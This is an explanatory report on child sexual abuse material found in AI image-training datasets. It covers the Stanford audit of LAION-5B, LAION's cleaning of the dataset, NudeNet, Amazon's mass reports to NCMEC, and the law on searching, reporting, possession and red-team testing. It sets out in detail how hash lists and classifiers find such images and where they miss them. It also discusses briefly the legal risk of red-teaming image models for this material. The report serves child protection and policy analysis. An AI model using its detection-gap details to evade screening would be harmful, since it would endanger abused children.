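3. It passed the matching links to C3P. Analysts there looked at the pictures and confirmed the match, rejected it or noted that they couldn't tell the person's age.
4. Around each confirmed image, the team ran a nearest-neighbour search. The searches produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which went through PhotoDNA in turn.
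5. Pictures that PhotoDNA did not match went to Thorn's classifier, which ran in a temporary cloud environment. The team sent the links with the highest scores to C3P.
6. Finally, the team compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from NCMEC. Thiel thought exact matching a poor method, but with so many pictures it still found a number of known images.

Confirming the matches before searching for similar images kept one false match from leading to others. Running the classifier only on pictures that were already suspect avoided most of the false alarms in the example above. The last step could also find known images that the first had missed because LAION's classifier wrongly scored them as safe.

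Few known images seem to have had lower scores, since LAION's later comparison covered the entire dataset and still found mostly pictures with very high scores. Thiel did give LAION the hashes of 92 samples that scored below 0.95, but ranking by $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ was still a good way to find known images. It may work less well for unreported ones, which nobody has been able to count.

Because the team deliberately chose the most suspicious links, its results can't simply be scaled up to the rest of the dataset. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes that the researchers examined only a small portion of the material. An estimate for the whole dataset would need a random sample, but at a rate of one suspect link in 2.6 million, a random sample of a million links would most likely contain none.

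### Who can get the tools

Most of these steps depend on another organisation's permission. PhotoDNA is free, but the European Commission notes that its licence is written to prevent any use other than detecting child sexual abuse. Thiel's team already had access because it used the service to screen social media posts in its other research. NCMEC also gave the team access to its database of cryptographic hashes for the audit.

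LAION got its lists from the IWF, which was already a partner, and C3P, which became one after the Stanford report. The lists arrived between February and April 2024, two to four months after LAION had withdrawn the dataset. A list's contents can also depend on what the recipient asks for. The IWF's first delivery had 1.5 million hashes and produced 11 matches. A second delivery, with a setting that included more kinds of image, had 2.2 million hashes and produced 17 matches.

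Companies can also buy the service from Thorn, which offers AI developers hash matching against its own database and a classifier for screening training data. An independent researcher without such a contract or partnership has no obvious way to run these checks. LAION has proposed a shared initiative to give researchers who build datasets access to hash lists.

Sharing lists of PhotoDNA hashes more widely is risky because researchers have partly reconstructed images from these hashes, so a leaked list could expose victims. Cryptographic hashes contain no visual information, so they are safer to share, but they can find only exact copies.

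A list of one kind of hash also can't be converted into a list of the other. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that an organisation may be unable to move a hash database to a new hash function. The new hashes have to be computed from the original images, which only a few organisations are allowed to keep. Thiel suggested that one of these organisations should compute perceptual hashes for every image it holds, which would allow a more thorough search.

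### What the search misses

Thiel's report calls its count a "significant undercount". According to IT World Canada, the report gives four causes: incomplete hash lists, pictures that had gone offline, no access to the pictures LAION originally downloaded, and the limited accuracy of classifiers for unsafe content.

The effect of dead links is the easiest to estimate. About 30% of the links checked were dead, so if abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other pictures, the original number would be $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, times what the team could find. Abuse images have probably disappeared faster, because child-protection bodies work to have them taken down. Thiel estimated that dead links would add 30% to 50% to the count. His "gut feeling" was that the true total, with other causes of undercounting included, was two to five times what the audit found.

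LAION disagrees with Thiel, calling its 2,236 matches an upper bound and writing that they refute claims of many thousands of links. Its claim holds only for exact copies of images that its partners knew about in July 2024. LAION's comparison could not find altered copies that Thiel's team had also missed, or images that nobody had reported. Thiel's multiple is a guess, but most of the images he describes as uncounted are ones that LAION could not have matched.

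The number of abuse images missing from the hash lists is hard to estimate. A list grows when someone reports an image and an analyst confirms it, so its coverage is best for pictures that have circulated widely for years. Sexton writes that the numbers his organisation handles reflect the limits of human capacity, not the amount of material online. In Thiel's audit, only the classifier could flag an unreported image, and it ran only on pictures that other methods had already marked as suspect. An unreported image with a low $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ score and no confirmed image nearby had almost no chance of being found.

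Pictures of teenagers are a harder problem that better access or more computing power wouldn't solve. Analysts can usually recognise a young child, but they may be unable to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Unless someone has identified the person, C3P's analysts can't confirm the picture as CSAM, and it is unlikely to enter a hash list. Classifiers have the same difficulty because they learn from labels that people assigned. For many of the intimate pictures that Thiel found in LAION-5B, nobody could tell whether the person shown was a minor at the time.

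## What have audits found, and how were the datasets cleaned?

In the Stanford audit of LAION-5B, Thiel's team listed 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. The other 2,218 may also include CSAM, because C3P's analysts could not confirm an image that had gone offline or showed someone of unclear age. By LAION's account, the 1,008 validated instances include both "CSAM" and "likely CSAM", so some of them are uncertain too.

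The team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The remaining entries looked less suspicious and are presumably much cleaner. But Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset, for any purpose, had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it.

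Earlier audits of LAION's data had looked for material other than child sexual abuse images. A review of LAION-400M led Google to shelve its first Imagen model but produced no count of abuse images. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told Bloomberg in 2023 that he knew of no CSAM in LAION-5B but had not reviewed the data in great depth. After the Stanford report, LAION withdrew LAION-400M as well. Google said none of its later Imagen models had used LAION data.

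### How LAION cleaned the dataset

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023 and planned to bring them back in the second half of January, The Register reported. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, did not come out until 30 August 2024.

Deleting the illegal links would have exposed them. Thiel told Hendrix that the repositories that store such datasets log every change, so an update that removed a few thousand links would have published a list of them. Anyone with an old copy could have made the same list by comparing the two versions. Thiel had started the project hoping to find and remove the links, and finished it convinced that the datasets needed a much more drastic overhaul.

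LAION got around the problem by removing far more than the illegal links. As LAION describes it, the cleaning went like this:

1. LAION collected hashes of known abuse images from C3P, the IWF and Thiel.
2. It compared them with the hashes it had computed for its own pictures in early 2023, and deleted every link that matched.
3. It also deleted tens of millions of other links with high $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ scores, most of which presumably led to legal pictures.
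4. It published the result in two versions. To get either, users must give their affiliation and agree to terms which warn that the data may contain disturbing pictures.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel (Stanford) | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without repeats | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

The three lists produced 2,861 matches, of which 625 were repeats. Thiel's list was tiny but matched the most links, probably because it came from an audit of this dataset. Even so, 1,400 of its hashes matched nothing, and LAION doesn't explain why. If those hashes belong to suspected images that Stanford found in LAION-5B, the cleaned version may still link to some of those images. But LAION says it removed all 1,008 validated links.

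The two versions differ in what else LAION removed. For "research", it removed links with a $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ score above 0.95 if a keyword filter, this time based on recommendations from child-protection organisations, also flagged the text. This removed about 65 million links, or 1.1%. For "research-safe", it removed every link that scored above 0.45, whatever the caption, which came to about 176 million links, or 3%. Someone who compares the original dataset with "research" therefore gets a list of removed links in which about one in 29,000 is suspect, compared with about one in 79,000 for "research-safe".

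LAION says it chose a cutoff of 0.95 because none of the matches scored lower, but Thiel had given it the hashes of 92 samples that did. LAION could remove those, but an unreported image with a similar score would have stayed in the research version. An unreported image with a score of 0.99 and an innocent caption would also have stayed, because the filter requires both a high score and suspicious text. LAION's 2021 filter had the same weakness. The research-safe version avoids it and is clearly the better choice for training an image generator, although LAION advises against using either version for commercial products.

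Re-LAION-5B's announced total is 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original, and neither cut-off accounts for a drop that large.

Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, presented the release as the first dataset of its kind "thoroughly cleaned" of links to suspected CSAM known to the IWF and C3P, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse*. The claim covers only known links, and that limit is central to the argument over how many abuse images the original dataset contained.

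### How many were there?

LAION, which treats its 2,236 matches as an upper bound, writes that they support a total of one to two thousand, "and not larger".

As LAION says, the figure probably overstates how many known abuse images someone could still reach through the dataset in 2024, because many of the links were dead. LAION's estimate of 1,228 dead links assumes that the Stanford team had found every live one. That is unlikely because the team's audit examined only half a percent of the entries, so the number of dead links may be lower.

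Links that were dead in 2024 could still have supplied pictures to a model trained in 2022. LAION needed the picture itself to compute a hash, and all but one of the 2,236 links were matched by image hash (the exception was matched by its address), so nearly all of them led to a picture when LAION processed them. A laboratory that downloaded the dataset at about the same time could have received almost all of those pictures. Some of the matched pictures may be legal, but exact matching also misses altered and unreported ones, so 2,236 is closer to a minimum than a maximum for the number available for training.

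The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of how many images they all missed. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch and mark $n_1$ fish, release them, later catch $n_2$ fish, and see how many of these, $m$, already have a mark. If the second catch is a fair sample, the lake holds about $n_1 n_2 / m$ fish. Here Thiel's list is the first catch, with 1,714 links, and the C3P and IWF lists together are the second, with up to 1,147. They have about 625 links in common, which gives

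$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{1{,}714 \times 1{,}147}{625} \approx 3{,}150$$

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a link more likely to be on the other. That isn't quite true here, because C3P checked Stanford's matches, and this dependence makes the estimate too low. Legal pictures on Thiel's list would make the estimate too high. It also leaves out images that none of the organisations could have known about. The estimate is crude, but it is well above LAION's upper bound and close to the 3,226 entries that Stanford suspected.

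Thiel guessed that the real total was two to five times what his team found. That means roughly 2,000 to 5,000 images if he was counting from the 1,008 validated ones, or 6,500 to 16,000 if he was counting from the 3,226 suspected ones. LAION's count of 2,236, which it offers as an upper bound, falls inside the lower range. Thiel also told Hendrix that the real total was not "massively bigger" than what his team could detect.

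The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a total of a few thousand known images, counting altered copies, fits all of these figures. LAION is right that nothing published so far supports a total in the tens of thousands, but it has no basis for treating its own count as the maximum.

### Who should have heard first?

LAION also objects to how it learned of the problem. It says it heard about the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the links for weeks or even months. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw normally tell the affected organisation first and give it time to make repairs. LAION argues that Stanford should have done the same, and that the delay left the links available for longer than necessary.

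This account seems broadly correct. Gizmodo reported that LAION took the dataset offline the day before the report was published, after receiving an embargoed copy. Thiel's team had been working since September. Since LAION needed only a day to withdraw the data, a private warning in the autumn could have prevented some downloads.

The comparison with software flaws has limits, because a software company that gets early notice can send its users a repair, while LAION had no way to reach everyone who had a copy. Stanford did report the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which could work to get the pictures themselves taken down. LAION had also had earlier warnings, since developers had been pointing out at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios. LAION's complaint is reasonable, but the dataset had been public for more than a year, and the complaint concerns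 only the last few weeks or months.

### What happens to old copies

When LAION withdrew the dataset, it asked users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links themselves. Few people could have removed the links without a hash list. This became easier in August 2024 with the release of Re-LAION-5B, because anyone with an old copy can now delete every entry that is missing from the new version. The same method works for a subset of the dataset or a collection of pictures downloaded from the links. It removes the illegal entries along with millions of others, and the person using it doesn't learn which ones were illegal.

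At least one group has checked its dataset against LAION's research-safe version. *MONET* (2026) describes a new dataset for image generators, drawn partly from LAION's old English-language links. The group kept only the LAION links that also appear in the research-safe version, which removed 1.29 million images. It then ran three classifiers for sexual content over the whole collection and dropped any image that at least one of them flagged, another 1.19 million. This left 118.6 million images, a loss of 2.1% in all. As a last check, the group manually inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of sexual images and found nothing harmful. The first step shows that the comparison is practical and removes little data. The last check is weaker evidence, because a search that starts from a few explicit pictures could easily miss rare abuse images elsewhere in the collection.

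LAION strongly urges laboratories to switch to the new version but can't force them to. Many copies were in public circulation when the report came out. Thiel told 404 Media that he had come to think the datasets should be scrapped, with perhaps a few copies kept for research.

### NudeNet

NudeNet is a contaminated dataset of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to train software that detects nudity. Unlike LAION-5B, it contains the images themselves. An academic file-sharing site had offered it for download since June 2019 without anyone stopping it.

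Mark Russo, a software developer, set off the dataset's removal by accident. He uploaded it to his Google Drive, not knowing what was in it, and Google suspended his accounts for child abuse content. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation but couldn't get into his accounts for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) published *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, which reports nearly 680 images that C3P knows or suspects to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful material showing minors. About 200 of the images sexualise children's bodies, and some show sexual acts involving children and teenagers. C3P sent a removal notice to the site hosting them, and the images are no longer available there.

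C3P also found "more than 120 images of identified or known victims". Some news reports turned this into a number of victims. Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025), for example, refers to images of more than 120 victims. But one child can appear in many images. NCMEC has received the images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. C3P doesn't say how many children appear in the NudeNet images, and the number could be much lower than 120.

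For its size, NudeNet was far more contaminated than LAION-5B. The 680 images are about one in 1,000 of those in NudeNet, compared with one suspect link in 2.6 million in LAION-5B. The comparison is a little unfair, because C3P's total includes harmful images that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. But images of known victims alone make up about one in 5,800, which is about 450 times LAION-5B's rate. The likely reason is that NudeNet's makers set out to collect nude pictures, some from sites where nobody had reliably checked ages. C3P did not search for unreported material, so the real number is probably higher.

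C3P counted more than 250 academic works that cite NudeNet, use it, or use a classifier trained on it. Of 50 that it examined more closely, 13 used the dataset and 29 used the classifier. C3P didn't say it chose the 50 at random, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. A group that used only the classifier never received the illegal images, although the classifier may have learned from them. Still, 13 projects is a lot for a dataset in which one image in a thousand was illegal. The dataset stayed available for six years, until an automatic scan of a private upload led to its removal.

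### Amazon's million reports

The largest figure in this field comes from Amazon, and the understanding of what it means has changed twice. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000. The headline said that AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet", and politicians and other journalists repeated the claim for months.

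In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn traces the mistake to NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for different things, such as an image that a model made, a user's request for one, or a real photograph found in training data. Amazon's reports were all about training data, and they didn't include the image, its hash or any explanation of the tick. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper published a correction a day later but said only that the total included attempts to create images.

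In January 2026, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports came from software that compared training data with a database of known abuse images, and Amazon removed the matches before training. The full Bloomberg story, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, quotes a spokesperson who said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" and so got many false positives.

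How many became clear in April. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) gave these figures for 2025:

- Its software flagged 1,098,047 images and videos, and Amazon reported all of them to NCMEC.
- Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as CSAM.
- The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

Only about one flagged item in 250 was an abuse image. Amazon hasn't said what kind of hash it used, but it was presumably a perceptual one, since exact matching has no threshold to loosen. Loosening a perceptual hash's threshold even slightly can produce many more false matches.

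Amazon's broad threshold was a sensible choice for cleaning a dataset. Amazon says in its transparency report that it scanned "billions of pieces" of public content. If that means at least two billion, it lost less than 0.06% of its data to false positives, and it probably caught altered copies that a stricter setting would have missed. Its mistake was using the same threshold for reporting. Amazon could have discarded everything its software flagged and had people review the matches before sending them to NCMEC, as it eventually did.

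The count of 4,376 confirmed items is firmer, but Amazon's own reviewers confirmed them, and the scan looked only for known material. It's hard to say whether Amazon's data was more contaminated than LAION's, because the rate depends on how many items Amazon scanned. If it scanned two billion, the rate would be about six times LAION's, and if it scanned ten billion, about the same.

Another reason the reports were of little use is that they didn't say where the images came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her staff could do nothing with them. NCMEC couldn't look for the source or ask a website to take the image down, so some of the pictures Amazon removed from its training data may have stayed online for months. Amazon's spokesperson said the company lacked the necessary information because of how it obtained the data. But according to the Senate Judiciary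 Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, an Amazon representative had given NCMEC a different explanation, that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" such information. By April, Amazon had been able to give NCMEC the web addresses it had for confirmed images. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

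Other companies seem to have handled this better. McNulty had told Bloomberg that their reports came in very small numbers but with enough detail for the police to act on. But *The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 2026) puts the number of reports NCMEC received in 2025 about CSAM in training data at more than 12,000, not counting Amazon's. That is nearly three times Amazon's confirmed total, so after the correction Amazon no longer stands out for the amount of material it found. Some of those 12,000 reports may also be false positives, and NCMEC doesn't say which companies sent them.

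NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 includes about 182,000 reports of people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to, most of whom had used AI tools on existing abuse images. That is far below the million that Amazon's reports seemed to suggest, but it is still a large number. Two months before the breakdown was published, Techdirt had concluded from McNulty's remark that the real volume of such reports was apparently tiny. The 182,000 reports concern what people do with finished models, not what the models were trained on.

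### Datasets that outsiders can't check

Amazon's self-reported figures are the closest thing to a large audit published in 2026. No independent search of a public image dataset for abuse images seems to have appeared that year. Outsiders have audited other large datasets for other problems. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) found a significant amount of personal information in a popular web-scraped dataset whose makers had tried to remove it. Thiel told Hendrix that some newer datasets are even larger than LAION-5B and may be harder to search.

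Most leading developers don't publish their datasets, so the public knows only what they choose to disclose. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it, like Google, has found possible CSAM in its training data and reported it. Meta would not say whether its scans had found any. Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, said "some of the biggest players", which he did not name, had asked for help cleaning datasets in the past year. He thinks anyone who collects a large part of the internet will get abuse images.

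Without access to the training data, outsiders can't easily test a company's assurances or an accusation against it. A lawsuit alleges that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on child abuse images and that Grok recreated victims' abuse, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). The allegation doesn't come from an audit, but a court may be able to order xAI to disclose what it trained on, which no outside researcher can do.

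## What does the law require of people who find, hold or test for this material?

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires developers to look for abuse images before they train a model on scraped pictures, so companies that do this do it voluntarily. The law applies once somebody knowingly finds an image, keeps it or makes a new one. Legislators wrote most of these rules with online platforms and offenders in mind, so the rules fit developers and auditors badly.

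### Searching and reporting

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a "provider" must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. The section does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. Congress raised the maximum fines in May 2024 from $150,000 and $300,000, according to the Code's amendment history.

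The reporting law therefore gives companies no reason to search for this material. Searching brings legal duties and the risk of a fine, which a company avoids if it never looks, because it then has nothing to report. Companies do have other reasons to search, such as their reputation and the possibility that victims will sue.

It is also unclear which developers count as providers. The term covers companies that offer the public electronic communication services, such as email, or remote computing services, such as cloud storage. Amazon and Google clearly qualify. A university group that assembles a dataset, or a start-up that only publishes weights, may not qualify. If it doesn't, it can still report material it finds, but this section of the law doesn't require it to.

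The contents of a report are at the provider's "sole discretion", which is how Amazon could file reports without the image or its source. Oregon makes a similar complaint about xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in a lawsuit described in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The state alleges that xAI has sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports since 2025 and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500, because the rest lacked necessary information.

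Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 contains a duty to report to the National Crime Agency, but the duty covers only what appears on search engines and on services where users share content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to alert the police to suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, and it forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. Neither law was designed for a developer that finds an abuse image in pictures it scraped itself, although individual EU countries may have stricter rules.

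The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the training data. Developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must publish a summary of what they trained on, using a European Commission template that has them describe what they did to avoid or remove illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. But a general description is enough. A developer can write that it used hash matching without disclosing which lists it used or how many matches it found, and the summary requirement doesn't oblige developers to take any such measures. Small models can also fall outside the rule, because the Commission's guidelines generally count a text-to-image model as general-purpose only if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, far more than someone uses to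 fine-tune an open model on a home computer.

### Keeping copies

The U.S. Code requires an American provider that has reported an image to preserve the contents of the report for one year, up from 90 days before 2024, so the provider can't simply delete every copy. It must also preserve other easily accessible files that may give context. The provider must store all of this material securely, restrict which employees can open it and follow the government's cybersecurity framework. It may keep the material for longer, but only to help reduce or prevent the sexual exploitation of children online.

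A developer in this position has to remove the image from its training data and store it elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* protects providers from most lawsuits and criminal charges over reporting and preserving the material. The protection probably doesn't cover training a classifier on the preserved images or using them to check what a model has memorised, because neither is reporting or preservation.

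People who aren't providers have much less protection. The federal possession offence has a defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The separate section of the U.S. Code on obscene images has a similar one. These defences don't help a researcher with a full copy of NudeNet, in which C3P found nearly 680 known or suspected images. The possession offence requires knowledge, but that protects the researcher only until they learn what the dataset contains.

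The same weakness is more serious in English law. A person charged with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason, or that they hadn't seen the image and had no cause to suspect it. But downloading counts as "making", which the legitimate-reason defence doesn't cover. A developer who unknowingly scrapes an abuse image commits no offence, because making requires knowledge that the picture is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. An auditor who downloads the same picture because it looks suspicious has that knowledge, and so faces more legal risk than the developer unless the 2003 defence for criminal investigations applies or prosecutors decide not to charge.

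In the EU, a 2011 directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally possess such images "without right". This wording allows possession for police work, and states may also use it to allow scientific work, so a researcher's legal position depends on the country.

People can also face consequences without being prosecuted. Mark Russo, the developer who lost his Google accounts over NudeNet, was building an app that detects nude pictures on the user's own device, and wanted the dataset to test it. 404 Media reports that his tip led C3P to investigate NudeNet. Google says it removes any CSAM it detects, reports it to NCMEC and may then review the rest of the account. The law required Google to report what it knew, but did not require it to lock Russo out for months.

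### Is a list of links illegal?

LAION-5B contained web addresses, not pictures. American law defines CSAM as a "visual depiction", and an address is not one because it only gives a location. In *United States v. Navrestad* (2008), a military appeals court overturned the distribution conviction of a soldier who had sent someone a link to an online folder containing abuse images. Advertising or offering such images through a link may still be a separate offence.

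German law, which applied to LAION, is stricter. German courts have treated posting a link to abuse images as making them accessible to others, which is an offence if done knowingly. LAION's liability would therefore have depended on what its staff knew. Before the Stanford report, they knew that some illegal links might remain, but not which ones. After the report came out in December 2023, continuing to publish the unchanged list would have been much harder to defend.

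Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to run or support a website in order to facilitate child sexual abuse. The UK government says this can include controlling or providing access to such a site. The offence requires intent, so it shouldn't cover publishing a research dataset that has a few links to abuse images among billions. Anyone who downloads the pictures from the dataset's links is in a different position from its publisher, because they then hold the images.

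### Are the weights themselves illegal?

No court appears to have decided whether the weights of a model trained on CSAM are CSAM. The question is serious under American law because the U.S. Code defines "visual depiction" to include undeveloped film and stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". Congress added the words about data in 1996, long before image generators, so that offenders couldn't avoid conviction by arguing that a file on a disk is only a string of numbers.

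Weights are also stored numbers from which a computer can produce pictures. But an ordinary image file and a model work differently. A viewing program $D$ turns a file $f$ into one particular picture, $x = D(f)$, just as a developer's chemicals turn a negative into one particular photograph. A generator needs more than its weights $\theta$. It also needs a prompt $c$ and random starting noise $\varepsilon$:

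$$x = G_\theta(c, \varepsilon)$$

The same weights produce a different picture for each combination of prompt and noise. If weights counted as a depiction of everything they could produce, a model that had never trained on an abuse image would still be illegal if some prompt could make it produce one. Many general-purpose image generators might then be contraband. Courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly, and this reading seems too broad for them to accept.

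Memorisation is a harder case. If a model reproduces one training image almost exactly whenever it receives a certain prompt, whatever random noise it starts from, then the weights and the prompt together work much like a compressed file. The original picture would show a real child, so it would fall under the clearest part of the definition. A model has plenty of room to store a few images this way, but not its whole training set. The billion weights of an early Stable Diffusion model take up about two gigabytes at two bytes each, less than one byte for each of the 2.32 billion English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B.

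Two copyright rulings from November 2025 differ on whether a model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model does not store or reproduce them. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German song lyrics. The models returned the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts, and the judges did not think it mattered that the text was spread across the parameters as numbers. Both rulings were open to appeal.

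The rulings conflict less than they seem to. On the evidence before the London judge, the model held no copies, while the Munich judges had seen the reproduced lyrics. For CSAM, this suggests that training on an abuse image doesn't by itself make a model's weights illegal, but that memorising one might. That also seems the most sensible reading of the American definition.

The analogy has limits. Copyright infringement depends on whether someone copied a particular work, while the criminal law also covers new images that copy nothing. Criminal liability usually requires knowledge, and a developer may not know what its model has memorised. Memorisation is also harder to prove in practice. GEMA's lawyers could prompt the model and print the lyrics, but anyone who used the same method to show that a model had memorised an abuse image would be generating the image.

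Britain has chosen to legislate on models separately. Its law on indecent photographs, like the American one, covers data that can be converted into a picture. Yet when a minister explained the new offence to the House of Lords, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government's position was that models fine-tuned to create CSAM were not yet illegal, including those that offenders had trained on large amounts of abuse imagery. That position doesn't bind a court, but it is good evidence that officials did not regard even deliberately contaminated weights as indecent images.

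The Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's summary, describes this as a "thing" made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or to help create them. A LoRA adaptor made for that purpose would seem to fit, but a general image generator accidentally trained on abuse images would not, because nobody made it for that purpose. The UK government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

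The UK government says the bill became law on 29 April 2026. The law firm Kingsley Napley says in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that the Act takes effect on 29 June 2026. But British acts of this size often come into force in stages, and the government's factsheet gives no starting date for this offence.

### Why testing can be a crime

Developers look for weaknesses in a model by attacking it themselves, which is called red teaming. This raises few legal problems for most kinds of harmful output. But if the test concerns CSAM and the safeguards fail, the tester's computer now holds an image that may be illegal, and the tester can't claim ignorance because they asked for it. American law also punishes attempts, so in theory a tester could face legal trouble even if the safeguards work.

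The Constitution further complicates the American position. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn (2024) writes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not other kinds, such as faked sexual images of real teenage girls. A tester can't rely on this distinction, because nobody knows before generating an image whether it will resemble a real child.

Pfefferkorn has since argued in the *New York Times* that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*). A company's lawyers have to go by the statute, which contains no exception for safety research. The risk of prosecution may still be mostly theoretical, since no prosecution of a good-faith tester seems to have become public.

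Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers want Congress to create a safe harbour for testing models, a rule that shields people from prosecution if they follow set conditions. Arkansas already has an exception in its own law, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn compares the situation to computer security, where the Justice Department adopted a policy protecting good-faith researchers in 2022, after major Russian hacks.

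Pixel Envy agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. That is a fair reason not to expect too much from a safe harbour, which would remove one obstacle for companies that already want to test. A safe harbour would also need to limit who may test and what happens to the images afterwards, or offenders could pose as researchers.

Britain has gone further with what its government calls a Technology Testing Defence, part of the Crime and Policing Act. It lets a minister permit chosen organisations to possess CSA image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what the models can do in order to prevent future crime. When the government announced its testing plan in November 2025, it named AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation as the intended testers. The defence depends on the minister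 using this power, so an independent researcher can't simply invoke it. Ofcom (the communications regulator) and the intelligence agencies have their own defences.

The same Act extends the ban on "paedophile manuals" to guidance on making abuse images with AI, which creates a new risk for people who study how offenders work. A detailed record of how a tester got past a model's safeguards could resemble such guidance, although the original offence has a defence for people with a legitimate reason to have a manual.

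### Protection for people who screen data

A safe harbour for testing models would not necessarily help someone who searches a dataset. A separate American bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, addresses dataset searches. Its sponsor, Senator Cornyn, says the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary best practices for screening training data for known CSAM, the National Science Foundation would support research into better methods, and companies that followed the practices would receive limited protection from liability.

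The bill before the U.S. Congress would require courts to dismiss any "cause of action" against an AI developer or data collector for detecting, removing or reporting CSAM in line with the framework, with certain exceptions. "Cause of action" normally means a civil claim, so the bill would probably leave the criminal law on possession unchanged. It also doesn't mention outside auditors, so it might not protect a group like Thiel's, which searched a dataset that somebody else had made.

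LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) records that Cornyn introduced the bill in July 2025 and that it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. Cornyn based his case for it partly on the misread count of "AI-related" reports from early 2025. Pfefferkorn pointed out that most of those reports came from Amazon. The mistake weakens the claim that AI-generated images had multiplied, but it hardly weakens the case for the bill, since Amazon was screening training data, the practice the bill addresses.

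### The lawsuits against xAI and Stability AI

A lawsuit filed against xAI in a federal court in California on 26 August 2026 may test some of these questions. The plaintiff is an anonymous woman called Jane Doe 1. AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that NCMEC identified her as a victim in the early 2000s and that people have shared pictures of the abuse online for almost twenty years. She alleges that Grok drew on those pictures to produce new abuse images of her, and that C3P identified some of the new images. She is asking the court to let her represent other victims, who number in the thousands according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*.

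Her argument about training rests largely on xAI's own terms. Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* reports her claim that the company treats Grok's output and public posts on X, the social network Grok is built into, as material it may train on. Abuse images posted on X and new ones made by Grok would then have entered the training data. The terms show that xAI could have used such images, but not that it did. Its filters may have removed them first, as Amazon's and Google's filters did with some of the abuse images in their data.

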